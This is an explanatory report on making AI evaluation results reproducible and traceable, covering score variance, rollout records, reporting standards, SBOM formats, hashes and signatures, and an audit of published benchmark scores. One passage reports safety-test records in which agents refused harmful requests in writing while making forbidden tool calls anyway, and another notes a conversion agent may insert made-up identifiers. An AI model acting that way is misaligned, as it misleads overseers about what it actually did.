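Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Above zero, two runs will usually differ unless the software fixes the random choices with a seed. The network warns that outputs still vary at zero, for example because of batching, even though the software then always takes the most probable token.

A provider's server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. The batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers, which affects the result because computers round after each step. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. The errors on real chips are far smaller, but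 they can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, just as a change in numerical precision can.

According to the network, providers may add further variation by serving the same model with different context lengths or levels of rounding, and a bug or a wrongly configured template can degrade the model without anyone noticing from the total score. The network recommends running a small trial first to check that the results roughly match the developer's published scores. Testers with their own hardware can fix the software version and batch size and so repeat a run almost exactly, which API customers cannot do.

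### How much difference a reviewer should accept

It would be unreasonable to demand identical text from a rerun, so the reviewer needs a tolerance for the score. Batzner and colleagues give a formula that helps to set one. If the assistant has probability p of answering a question correctly, two independent runs agree on that question with probability p² + (1 − p)², because it is either right both times or wrong both times. Averaged over all the questions, the expected agreement is

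p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2Var(p),

where p̄ is the average probability and Var(p) is its variance across questions. Very easy and very hard questions raise the agreement, because the assistant nearly always gets them right or nearly always gets them wrong.

For the helpdesk assistant, p̄ is about 0.87. If all the questions were equally hard, about 226 of the 1,000 would be expected to switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, giving an expected agreement of 77 percent. If the assistant always got the same 870 right, none would switch. In a real test, the expected number of switches will be between 0 and 226.

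The total score moves much less, because most of the gains and losses cancel out. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the two totals is the square root of the expected number of switches, which is at most √226, or about 15 questions. A buyer who has only the supplier's total could therefore accept any result within 30 questions of 870, which is two standard deviations. The buyer's earlier result of 868 is well within that range, but 835 would need an explanation.

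With both per-item files, the buyer can count the questions that switched between right and wrong and set a tighter limit on the net change. If 40 questions switched, the limit falls to 2√40, or about 13 questions. A run that gained 20 correct answers and lost 20 would show only ordinary noise. If it gained five and lost 35, the net drop of 30 would be just within the looser limit but would almost certainly have a cause, such as a changed filter, and the buyer could read the 35 answers to look for it. These limits only apply to reruns with the same questions. An outside laboratory that writes its own questions also has to allow for the effect of that choice.

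Agents need more than one run per task, because an early difference can change the rest of the attempt. Researchers at Princeton University made this case to NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. They point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one fails on the same tasks every time, so its owner can fix those failures or keep it away from those tasks, while the other fails unpredictably on different tasks in each run. The researchers want testers to publish the variation between runs for each task, which requires a record of every run, not only the best or the last.

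### Agents and preserved rollouts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with everything the agent saw and did, the state of its environment, the timing and the outcome. Masters and colleagues argue that researchers should publish rollouts because a score depends on how someone chose to count them. They audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None of them showed how many attempts had failed, crashed or been skipped next to the headline score. In 31 cases the software dropped failures without any visible count, in 11 it silently included them in the score, and in 9 it logged them somewhere else. (The cases add up to 51 because the auditors split one repository in two.)

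They also list 37 pairs of programs or conventions that give different figures for what is supposedly the same evidence. For example, one monitoring standard's count of input tokens includes stored text that the model reuses, while Anthropic counts that text separately, so the two totals can differ by a factor of two. One entry is less convincing because its cost difference of $14.41 appears to come from comparing one coding benchmark with two others, which would not be the same evidence.

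The proposed remedy is a *rollout card*, which contains the rollouts, the name and version of every rule used to score them, and a "drops manifest", a list of what each score leaves out. For example, if a score uses only the final answer, the manifest would list the tool calls and the time taken as omitted. If the publisher has to withhold part of the record for privacy or licensing reasons, the card includes a note of what is missing and why.

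Masters and colleagues regraded outputs that others had published, using different counting rules, to measure how much the rules matter. Scores moved by only 0.6 points on HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and 1.0 point on GPQA, which tests science questions. On BrowseComp, where agents search the web for hard-to-find facts, changing the grader moved the score by 4.17 points and changed the verdict on 274 of 5,064 answers.

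The effect was larger on τ-bench, which simulates customer service and so is closest to the helpdesk. One kind of grader checks whether the agent left the customer database in the correct state, and others check whether it made the expected tool calls. The choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both approaches are reasonable, since a broadband company might care mostly about the final state of a customer's account but would also want to know if the agent had looked up another customer's bill in the process.

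The largest change, 20.9 points, came from MLE-Bench, which uses data-science competitions. The same submissions passed 34.2 percent of the time if they had to beat the median competitor and 13.3 percent if they had to win gold. Gold medals are naturally rarer, and a report can avoid misleading readers by stating the threshold. The τ-bench result is better evidence for the proposal because readers are much less likely to ask about the grader. Masters and colleagues chose benchmarks that already had at least two public rules, so their figures show what can happen but not how often.

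Researchers can use preserved rollouts to answer questions that the original testers did not ask. Masters and colleagues did this with two sets of published records, without running any agent again. The records from GAP, a safety test, include both the agents' written replies and their tool calls. In 1,002 of the 4,855 cases with a safe written reply (20.6 percent), the agent had made a forbidden tool call anyway, and in nearly all of those 1,002 cases it had refused the harmful request in writing. In the records from MAESTRO, a collection of tests for teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586, a difference that matters to buyers who pay by the token. Such archives are still rare, since most public releases preserve only the final outputs.

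### What the reporting standards ask for

Other groups have also proposed what testers should report, though most of their proposals ask for less detail about individual runs. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary for each model. This format is separate from the Evaluation Cards project, which is covered in the section on checking published documents. An EvalCard lists the kinds of input and output and the languages tested. For each benchmark it gives the score, the metric and the prompting method, and it has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. It has no set place for the temperature, the harness version or the per-item outputs, although developers can link to their evaluation code in a footnote.

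Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in the card for three models from public documents. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they could not determine the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 benchmark scores. The developer of Qwen3-4B-Base advertised training in 119 languages but did not clearly state which it had tested, so the researchers had to work out a list of 63 from the benchmarks. The developers of OLMo 2, who are unusually open, gave a single safety average of 80.6 over six datasets, so readers could not tell whether the model did worse on toxicity or on bias. Readers would need these basic facts well before they needed details such as the batch size.

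Eval Factsheets, a questionnaire from 2025, covers the evaluation method: who created it, what it measures, how it works and how reliable it is. Batzner and colleagues place it among the proposals that do not cover low-level run settings. STREAM, also from 2025, is a proposed standard for the reports that developers publish with their models. It began with tests of chemical and biological risks and asks for enough detail that outsiders can judge how rigorous a test was. This is a different aim from letting outsiders repeat the test, which may be undesirable for dangerous subjects.

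NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, is closer to a manual for the people who run the tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft on January 30, 2026. Its voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft suggests that testers consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

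NIST took comments on the draft of AI 800-2 until March 31 and does not appear to have published a final version. The international network's document still linked to the initial draft in July. A contract that cites AI 800-2 should therefore identify the draft and its date, or the supplier and the buyer may later use different versions.

The network's guidance builds on the NIST draft and is the most specific of these sources about the log. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as the network's first such guidance. It asks testers to number versions of the evaluation, state whether safeguards were on, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. If a second model grades the answers, it asks them to keep that model's logs too. The labels matter because testers often adjust their prompts until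 the scores improve. The network tells them to do this on one set of questions and report results from another. A reviewer can check this only if the testers kept the earlier runs. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of models and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents. It also mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires reproducible evaluations, a duty discussed in the section on legal requirements.

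### How strict a standard should be

A strict standard rejects a result if important fields are missing. This gives testers a reason to save the information, and readers can rely on the results it accepts. But if Every Eval Ever had required the inference platform, it would have rejected 98 percent of its rows and lost much of the evidence about what testers leave out. Strict rules can also produce false precision, because a contributor who must enter a temperature but doesn't know it may enter the software's default.

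A permissive standard has the opposite problem. It accepts results submitted with only a name and a score, so people feel no pressure to add more. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories may keep omitting important details, and a reader who sees a result in a well-organized database may trust it too much.

An archive should accept old results as they are and mark the gaps, because nobody can go back and save the settings of a run from 2023. For a new run, this information takes very little effort to collect. Logs from Inspect, a widely used harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, already include software versions, generation settings and the trace of each item. A supplier that uses such a tool has little excuse for sending the buyer only a total score.

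Five runs per question cost about five times as much as one, and removing customers' personal data from transcripts before sharing them also costs money. The network leaves open which practices testers with small budgets should put first. For the helpdesk, the per-item file seems the best place to start. With it, the buyer can apply a different scoring rule, look for dropped questions and find the topics on which the assistant fails, all without paying for another run. Repeating only a sample of perhaps 100 questions would be enough to estimate roughly how many answers change.

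As with the "not disclosed" row in the manifest, the buyer should accept "unknown" when the supplier cannot find out. Few testers write even that. In the Every Eval Ever database, 18 percent of runs have the platform marked as unknown and 81 percent don't report it at all.

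## Connecting the records with versions, hashes and signatures

The supplier now has a manifest for the configuration it tested, helpdesk-a91c07, and a run record with 870 correct answers. The buyer has a sales document with a promised figure of 87 percent. To check it, the buyer has to trace the figure from the document to the run record and then to the manifest, and has to know whether anyone has edited them since March.

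### What a usable link contains

Most AI documents point to each other with ordinary web links, which lead to whatever is at the address when a reader follows them. Suppose the supplier's evaluation report links to the web page of its system card, and the supplier later replaces version 4 on that page with version 5, which includes the account-security filter. The link still works, and a reader who follows it after the change will think the supplier tested the assistant with the filter.

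A traceability link prevents this mistake if it names a fixed version of its target, states how the two records relate, and includes a content hash of the target so that readers can detect a change. A reader can ask the supplier for "version 4", but a hash alone doesn't tell them where to find the document. The hash is still needed because the supplier could correct a sentence in version 4 without changing the version number, and readers could detect that change only by checking the hash.

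The link has to state the relation because readers can draw very different conclusions from different relations:

| Relation | Helpdesk example | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Component of | The March snapshot is a component of helpdesk-a91c07 | Replacing the snapshot changes the product |
| Tested on | The supplier ran the March test on helpdesk-a91c07 | The 870 is a measurement of this configuration |
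| Replaces | helpdesk-3fd2e8 replaces helpdesk-a91c07 | The older configuration is out of date; its score may or may not still apply |
| Result carried over from | The supplier quotes the March result for helpdesk-3fd2e8 | Nobody tested the new configuration, but the supplier believes the result still applies |

With the filter, the assistant would get only 815 of the questions right, so the supplier would be wrong to carry the result over. But a buyer who sees that label at least knows to ask why the supplier thinks the old result applies. If the system card for the new configuration listed the March report under "Evaluations" without the label, the buyer would probably assume that the supplier had tested the product on sale.

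Hashes also mean that a record can only link to earlier records. The run record can include the manifest's hash because the manifest existed first, but adding the run record's hash to the manifest would change the manifest, so it would no longer match the hash in the run record. A supplier that wants readers of the manifest to find the tests therefore needs a separate list of links. An outside laboratory can also publish such a list without asking the supplier to edit anything.

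### SPDX and CycloneDX

Software companies already keep structured lists of this kind, called software bills of materials (SBOMs). An SBOM lists a program's components so that users can quickly check, for example, whether a newly discovered security flaw affects them. The two most common formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP, now cover AI models too.

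SPDX 3 describes a model as an `AIPackage`. In a minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group, a sentiment classifier has its version, 1.1.2, in the field `software_packageVersion` and a single test result in `ai_metric`, with the key "f1" (a common accuracy measure for classifiers) and the value 0.4669192. The metric entry has only a key and a value, so a reader can't tell from it which texts the classifier was tested on. A separate field, `metricDecisionThreshold`, is for the cut-off used to produce a score, such as a probability of 0.5.

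SPDX can record the test data in a relationship, which is a small separate record with a `from`, a `to` and a type. The types in SPDX's *RelationshipType* include `testedOn`, which links from a model to its test dataset, `contains` for components, `configures` for settings and `hasEvidence` for supporting documents. The helpdesk supplier could use these to state that the system contains the March snapshot and has the run record as evidence. However, SPDX doesn't connect `testedOn` to `ai_metric`, so if someone tests a model on two question sets and gets 0.87 and 0.78, readers can match the scores to the sets only if the tester includes each set's name in the metric's key.

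No SPDX relationship type means exactly "replaces", although `amendedBy` and `descendantOf` come close, and none means "result carried over from". SPDX defines its catch-all type, `other`, as having no direction, so a reader could not tell which of the two configurations the supplier had tested.

SPDX (2026) published a release candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January, and no final version appears to have followed. The release candidate has 76 relation types instead of 59 (Bennet, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, 2026). It also adds categories of evidence such as logs and observations, but the *metric* field still holds only a key and a value.

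CycloneDX has better links between documents. Its *BOM-Link* format, `urn:cdx:serialNumber/version#bom-ref`, can identify a document, a version of that document and one component inside it. The version number doesn't prevent edits to the document, but CycloneDX also lets authors attach a hash to a reference.

When a program finds several versions of a component's inventory, CycloneDX advises using the most recent. This suits someone looking for security flaws, but a reviewer of an old test needs the version that the tester cited.

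CycloneDX stores test results under `performanceMetrics`, in the `modelCard` part of the file. Each result can have a `type`, a `value`, a `slice` (the subset of the data) and a `confidenceInterval`. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, shows how to fill them in for Qwen-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The guide identifies the model by its full 40-character commit ID, in both the package address and the version field. But it links to the model card by a web address with no commit ID, so Alibaba could rewrite the card without breaking the link.

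The guide's example also gives the wrong confidence interval for Qwen-7B's MMLU score. The score is 58.2 percent, but the interval runs from 94.28 to 95.72. It appears to be centered on the confidence level instead of the score, since the explanation describes it as "95% ±0.72". With the same margin, the interval around 58.2 would run from 57.48 to 58.92. A program that checks only whether the fields are present and correctly formatted would accept the wrong numbers, and hashing or signing the file would not reveal the error.

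CycloneDX can hold more evidence than this example uses. `formulation` can describe the workflow that tested a component, `citations` can record who supplied a field's value, and `compositions` can state whether a list of parts is complete. The helpdesk supplier could use `compositions` to mark its list as incomplete, because the developer has not disclosed its filters. It could use `citations` to show that the 870 came from its own test and not from the developer.

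### Hugging Face, Croissant Tasks and PROV

Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, lets them put test results in a block called `model-index` at the top of the model card. Each result has a `task`, a `dataset`, one or more `metrics` and an optional `source`. The `dataset` can include a `revision`, which is the commit of the test data. The block has no matching field for the model's commit, because it sits in the model's own repository and readers take it to describe the files next to it. If the developer uploads new weights without updating the block, the old score appears beside the new model. A reader can look up which weights were in the repository when the developer added the score, but those may not be the weights the developer tested.

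The site also has an optional `verifyToken` field that readers can use to check that Hugging Face ran an evaluation itself. The format is of little use to the helpdesk supplier, because the developer of its rented model has not published the weights and the supplier has no model repository for the results.

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format built around the test. A `TaskProblem` describes the benchmark, including the input data, the form of the answers and the metrics. A `TaskSolution` describes one model's attempt, with an `isBasedOn` field that points to the problem and an `output` field that can point to the answers. An `EvaluationTask` holds the scores, and in a valid file its `evaluatedSolution` field must point to exactly one `TaskSolution`. A reader can start from a score and reach the model, the questions and the individual answers,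 which the metric fields of SPDX and CycloneDX do not allow.

Croissant Tasks has no term of its own for a version or a hash. In its MMLU example, the model is "OpenAI GPT API - Small", which could refer to many different snapshots, and the address of the test data doesn't specify a commit. The researchers also wrote instructions for an AI agent that converts published papers to the format. If a paper gives no address for the model's answers, the agent may enter a made-up identifier, so a file can pass the format check even though nobody can retrieve the answers.

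This is less of a problem for the researchers' own purpose, which is to let people or AI agents rebuild a test from its description instead of rerunning the original code. They tried this with an AI agent on five benchmarks from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, with one model per benchmark. The agent correctly implemented an average of 97.1 percent of the metrics when it worked from the Croissant files and 90 percent when it worked from the original papers. The whole difference came from one brain-scan benchmark. The trial is good evidence that the format can describe quite different tests, but much weaker evidence that it works better than a paper.

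PROV, which the web standards body W3C published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for recording where things came from. It distinguishes entities (such as files), activities (such as a test run) and agents (people, organizations or software). In PROV, the March run `used` the manifest and the question set, the per-item file `wasGeneratedBy` the run, and the total `wasDerivedFrom` the per-item file. PROV also has `wasRevisionOf`, which is close to "replaces", and `specializationOf`, which could connect a dated snapshot to the alias that pointed to it.

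PROV expresses the relations in an evaluation well, but it has no standard fields for scores, temperatures or hashes. Users have to add their own, so two suppliers using PROV could produce records that the same program cannot compare. For the helpdesk, it seems most practical to keep the inventory in CycloneDX or SPDX, record the run in Croissant Tasks or a format such as Every Eval Ever, and use PROV for the relations those formats lack.

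### How hashes and signatures protect a link

SHA-256, the most common content hash, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. To check a link, the reader computes the hash of the file they received and compares it with the hash in the link.

The comparison has to use the whole hash. The label helpdesk-a91c07 contains only the first six characters, which have 16⁶, or about 17 million, possible values. A dishonest supplier could write a second manifest with a different system prompt and keep adding spaces until its hash also began with a91c07. An ordinary laptop could do this in about a minute. Finding a second file that matches all 64 characters is far beyond any computer. The CycloneDX guide similarly uses seven characters of the commit ID for references within a file and the full ID to identify the model.

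A hash also protects a run record only if someone who changes the record can't change the hash too. If the supplier publishes both on the same web page, anyone who can edit the page can replace both. The buyer can easily guard against this by copying the hash into the purchase contract in March. Readers who have no earlier copy of the hash need a digital signature instead.

The signer has two matching keys, a private one that only they hold and a public one that they give to everyone. Only someone with the private key can create the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format and a tool for signing models in this way. A developer who releases an open-weight model would use it as follows:

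1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and the configuration files as well as the weights.
2. It lists the file names with their hashes and computes one overall hash from the file hashes.
3. It puts the list and the overall hash into a short statement in a format called in-toto.
4. It signs the statement with the developer's private key and saves the result as a separate file, so that the weights stay unchanged.
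5. A person who downloads the model computes all the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

The person must also check that the public key belongs to the developer, because otherwise an impostor could sign a modified model with their own key. A service called Sigstore makes this easier by tying each signature to an identity, such as an email account, and recording it in a public log. Developers can search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name.

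People can use in-toto statements, also called in-toto attestations, for more than model files. Each has a `subject`, which identifies one or more files by name and hash, a `predicateType`, which states the type of claim, and a `predicate`, which contains the claim. One standard claim type is for test results. Its `result` field can be PASSED, WARNED or FAILED, and other fields list the configuration files and the names of the tests that passed and failed. The helpdesk supplier could list 870 question numbers under `passedTests` and 130 under `failedTests`, but the format has no field for "87 percent". The supplier would also have to choose a pass mark before filling in `result`. It could define its own claim type with a numerical score, but other people's software would not recognize it at first.

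The subject is harder to choose for a hosted product. The helpdesk supplier doesn't have the developer's weights, so it can only name its own manifest as the subject, and the manifest may describe the system incorrectly. Unlike a developer who signs the actual files of an open-weight model, the supplier is vouching for a list of parts that it partly copied from the developer.

### Tracing the 870 to the individual answers

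The supplier needs three records for the helpdesk assistant:

| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Model record, version 1 | Published by the developer; snapshot assist-2026-03-12; hash of the weights not published |
| System manifest helpdesk-a91c07 | The nine components tested in March, each with its version or "not disclosed" |
| Run record 6f1d | March 16, 2026; question set 3; harness 1.4; 870 correct and 130 wrong, including 6 timeouts |

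It then writes the links in a separate list and signs it. The hashes below are shortened for reading, but the real list would have all 64 characters of each hash.

| From | Relation | To | Hash of the target | Closest existing term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report, "87 percent" | derived from | run record 6f1d | 77f2c9… | PROV `wasDerivedFrom` |
| Run record 6f1d | has outputs | per-item file, 1,000 rows | 1be653… | Croissant Tasks `output` |
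| Run record 6f1d | used questions | question set 3 | c8035a… | Croissant Tasks `isBasedOn` |
| Run record 6f1d | tested on | manifest helpdesk-a91c07 | a91c07… | Croissant Tasks `evaluatedSolution` |
| Manifest helpdesk-a91c07 | has component | model record, version 1 | d40b8e… | SPDX `contains` |
| Manifest helpdesk-3fd2e8 | replaces | manifest helpdesk-a91c07 | a91c07… | PROV `wasRevisionOf` |

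The buyer starts with the 87 percent result in the evaluation report and checks the supplier's signature on the list. The first link leads to run record 6f1d. The buyer downloads the record, computes its hash and gets 77f2c9…, so this is the file the supplier's signature covers. The record shows 870 correct answers out of 1,000.

Next the buyer opens the per-item file, whose hash also matches. It has 1,000 rows, so nobody has dropped any questions. The buyer adds up the scores and gets 870. Six of the 130 rows that scored zero have no answer, which agrees with the six timeouts in the run record. A short program could do all of this in a few seconds.

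The buyer then reads some of the answers. In row 412, a customer asks how much notice they must give to cancel a contract. The expected phrase is "30 days". The assistant replied that customers no longer have to give 30 days' notice and can leave at once, which is false. The harness marked the answer correct because it contained the phrase. The buyer can now search the other 869 answers marked correct for similar mistakes.

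The remaining links lead to the manifest for the version the supplier tested. Its hash matches, and the list shows that helpdesk-3fd2e8 has replaced that version. The manifests for the two versions differ only in the account-security filter. There is no "result carried over from" link, so the supplier has not claimed that the 870 applies to the product on sale. The tested version's manifest also links to the developer's model record. The buyer can check that this record is unchanged, but it contains no hash of the weights, so the buyer must rely on the developer's promise about the snapshot.

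### What a signature proves

According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a signature on an AI inventory assures readers only that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. For the helpdesk, the signature proves that the supplier vouched for this list of links, and the hashes in the list extend that proof to the exact files it links to. If row 412 reflects badly on the supplier, the supplier cannot replace the file unnoticed or claim that the buyer altered it.

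Every signature and hash in the example is valid, but the assistant gave a customer false advice that was scored as a correct answer. The supplier signed an accurate record of a lenient test. An independent laboratory's signature would be more persuasive because the laboratory doesn't profit from a high score. However, the laboratory could make the same scoring mistake.

The signature also does not show that customers get the configuration in the manifest. The supplier could sign the March records truthfully and then serve a cheaper model in July. Outsiders need other methods to detect this, such as comparing the live service's answers with the recorded ones or asking for hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running.

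A supplier could also run the test ten times and sign only the best run, and all the links from that run would still be correct. Readers would be more likely to notice if the supplier had to enter each run in a public log before starting it, because the log would show ten entries and only one published result. This still depends on the supplier registering every run.

### Who uses these methods

Signatures and hashes are becoming normal for ordinary software. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries issued the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Compared with the 2021 version, it adds an author signature, a version number for the SBOM and a hash for each component, according to ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre.

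Guidance for AI is less settled. The G7 group's list from May 2026 includes a hash of the model, the version and components of the whole system, and the author's signature, but the group says none of it is mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 fields in the list and object that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They want a smaller set that developers and customers agree on. Otherwise, they argue, some companies will do too little and others will spend money collecting data of little use.

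Friedman and Leiserson describe the use of AI bills of materials as still "nascent". Several companies sell tools for creating them, at least two open-source projects offer such tools, and more than one major contractor has told Friedman and Leiserson that it keeps these inventories. This is thin evidence, since the contractors are unnamed and their inventories are not public. Friedman and Leiserson also campaign for wider use, so they have no obvious reason to understate current use.

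Model signing has at least one large user, NVIDIA, which began signing the models it publishes in its NGC catalog in 2025, using the OpenSSF format. Those signatures protect the model files but not the test results. Benjelloun and colleagues still list adoption among the challenges for Croissant Tasks, and suggest that major conferences may have to require its use. There is no sign that AI developers use PROV to publish their evaluations.

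No leading developer appears to publish a complete chain, in which hashes link a signed result to both the tested configuration and the individual answers. Some may keep one internally, but outsiders cannot tell. As a result, there are no figures on how much a chain costs to run or how many errors it catches. The technical part takes little money or effort, because the hashing and signing tools are free and the helpdesk's list has only six rows. Developers probably have stronger reasons to withhold the individual answers, which can expose test questions, customers' data and embarrassing mistakes.

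## Checking published documents for missing links

No leading developer appears to publish a complete chain, so a reviewer usually starts with a PDF, a web page and perhaps a leaderboard, and has to work out which connections are missing. Suppose the helpdesk supplier had sent only a brochure with the 87 percent, a link to its system card and the name of the rented model. A simple program could check whether the brochure gives a snapshot, a temperature and a number of questions, and whether the link still works, but not whether the supplier used the stated temperature or whether the missing details are in an unpublished file.

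Evaluation Cards appears to be the most extensive check of this kind. It is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation Cards*) applied it in June 2026 to 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Their abstract gives 101,843 results, which is a good reason to note the date of any count. They chose the fields to check from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and refined the tool through interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations. They kept only items that normally leave evidence in published documents, so a card cannot reveal runs that a supplier never published.

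### Joining benchmarks, runs and models

Evaluation Cards combines benchmark descriptions, scores with their test settings, and facts about models. The descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a separate tool that uses a language model to write each one from the benchmark's paper and repository, then checks the text against those sources. The scores and settings come from Every Eval Ever, and the facts about models, such as their release dates and sizes, come from two public catalogs.

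The program splits each test record into single results, replaces the names in them with standard ones, and attaches the matching benchmark description. For example, one record from HELM contains six scores for GPT-4o. Five are for benchmarks that other organizations also use, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, so the program groups each one with the other results for that benchmark. The sixth is the average of the other five, so the program labels it as a summary and leaves it out of overall rankings, because including it would count the same answers twice.

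Names cause most of the difficulty. The program looks up each name in a table of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capitalization and punctuation, so "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" match. If there is still no match, it removes a few known endings, such as those that mark a compressed copy of a model, and tries again. It keeps any name that remains unmatched and flags it for a person to review.

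Reuel and colleagues sampled 200 names each of models, metrics and benchmarks and checked the program's matches by hand. The program was right for 98.3 percent of models, 86.7 percent of metrics and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. They had refined the matching rules on the same collection, so accuracy on new data may be lower. Errors in benchmark names can distort the audit, because merging two benchmarks makes their scores appear to conflict, and splitting one benchmark in two makes a second tester's result look like the only result for that benchmark.

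Results correctly matched to the same model name can still come from different versions of the model. The program files `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` under GPT-4o and keeps the date as a separate tag. This helps someone who wants every GPT-4o score, but a reviewer has to open the tag to see which snapshot each tester used. If the tester wrote only "GPT-4o", there is no date to recover. The program also files compressed copies under the original model's name, although numerical precision can change the answers. It keeps the original wording of every name, so a careful reader can still tell the copies from the original.

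### The path from a benchmark family to a metric

Most leaderboards reduce a result to a model, a benchmark and a score. Evaluation Cards instead gives each score a path with up to five levels:

1. The family is a group of related benchmarks, such as all versions of MMLU.
2. The composite is a published collection that combines several benchmarks. Some benchmarks don't belong to one.
3. The benchmark is a single test with its own questions and scoring method.
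4. The split is a part of the benchmark, such as algebra or one programming language.
5. The metric is the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

With the path, a reader can tell when two "MATH" scores come from different sets of questions. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" starts at the MATH family, then goes to a collection by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the 500-problem test MATH-500, a split for advanced mathematics, and finally the metric, which is accuracy.

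However, the path does not show how the tester ran the model. Elsewhere, Reuel and colleagues give Artificial Analysis's MATH-500 score for GPT-5 as 98.9 percent. The two figures may come from different reasoning settings or different splits, and a reader would have to open the underlying records to find out.

### How the program computes the four signals

Each result then gets four signals, which are warnings or summaries for the reader. The last column applies them to the helpdesk test.

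| Signal | Calculation | Helpdesk test |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if the temperature or maximum number of tokens is missing; for agents, also if the harness, evaluation plan or run limits are missing | Temperature, token limit and harness are present; the supplier still has to add the plan and the run limits |
| Completeness | Scores 28 fields per benchmark from 0 to 1 and takes the average | Probably low, because the supplier's question set has no public description |
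| Provenance | Labels the tester as the developer, an outsider or a collaboration; notes other reporters and any risks linked to the benchmark | The supplier is the only reporter |
| Comparability | Flags scores that differ by more than 5 percent of the metric's range, between setups or between reporters | 87.0 percent without the account-security filter and 81.5 percent with it, so flagged |

A single missing field triggers the reproducibility flag. The completeness score gives partial credit, so a field with four parts scores 0.5 if two of them are present. For comparability, the program subtracts the lowest score from the highest and divides the difference by the metric's full range. The published formula groups reporters only as developers, outsiders or collaborations, so it would treat two outside laboratories as one party. But the examples compare individual organizations, so the program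 presumably does too.

The 5 percent threshold is easy to understand but doesn't depend on the size of the test. The AIME 2025 set has 30 problems, so two runs that differ by two problems are 6.7 points apart and get a flag, though chance could easily explain the gap. If the helpdesk assistant dropped from 870 to 830 on the same 1,000 questions, the 4-point gap would get no flag, though chance could reasonably explain a drop of only 30 questions, not 40. A reviewer who has the per-item files should use those instead.

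The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* uses Claude Opus 4.7 as an example. A badge near the top of the model's page shows that 14 of 39 reported scores, or 36 percent, have enough documentation for someone to rerun the test. The page also shows that 12 of the 39 come from Anthropic. Readers can choose between a plain-language summary and a detailed research view, where they can open each benchmark to see every reported score, its source and its settings. The project gives no grades or pass marks, because a developer could advertise a high documentation score as evidence of a good test.

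### What the audit found

The main results have different denominators, so they need to stay with the percentages:

| Finding | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic reproducibility field | 48,698 of 50,461 | 96.5% |
| Basic fields filled in developers' reports and in outsiders' reports | 180 model-benchmark pairs with both | 0.0% and 16.6% |
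| Model-benchmark pairs with only one reporter | 49,865 pairs | 98.2% |
| Metric groups from several organizations whose scores diverge beyond the 5 percent threshold | 94 of 181 | 51.9% |
| Fields filled for the median benchmark | 635 benchmarks | 10.7% |

The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6 percent of the combinations, and the temperature from 93.9 percent. For agents, the evaluation plan and run limits were always missing. GPT-5 was one of the best-covered models, but 202 of its 213 results lacked a basic field, which is little better than average.

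The 51.9 percent figure applies only to the 181 groups in which several organizations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, not to all published scores. About 900 model-benchmark pairs have more than one reporter, and 7.2 percent of those, or roughly 65, have a flagged difference. Most of the others apparently had no scores that the program could compare. Large disagreements are therefore common among the few results that allow a direct check, but the audit cannot show how often the other 98.2 percent would pass one.

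Reported scores can differ without anyone having made a mistake. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9 percent for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact, another evaluator, reported 61.8 percent. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two evaluators may have tested different models. Of the 166 models with MMLU-Pro scores from at least two organizations, only 6 have a flagged difference, which suggests that agreement is possible.

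Two reporters may also be publishing the result of the same test. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7 percent, reported by LLM Stats, to 98.9 percent. Reuel and colleagues describe LLM Stats in an appendix as a leaderboard aggregator, meaning it collects scores from elsewhere. If an aggregator copies a developer's score, the database shows a second reporter even though nobody has repeated the test.

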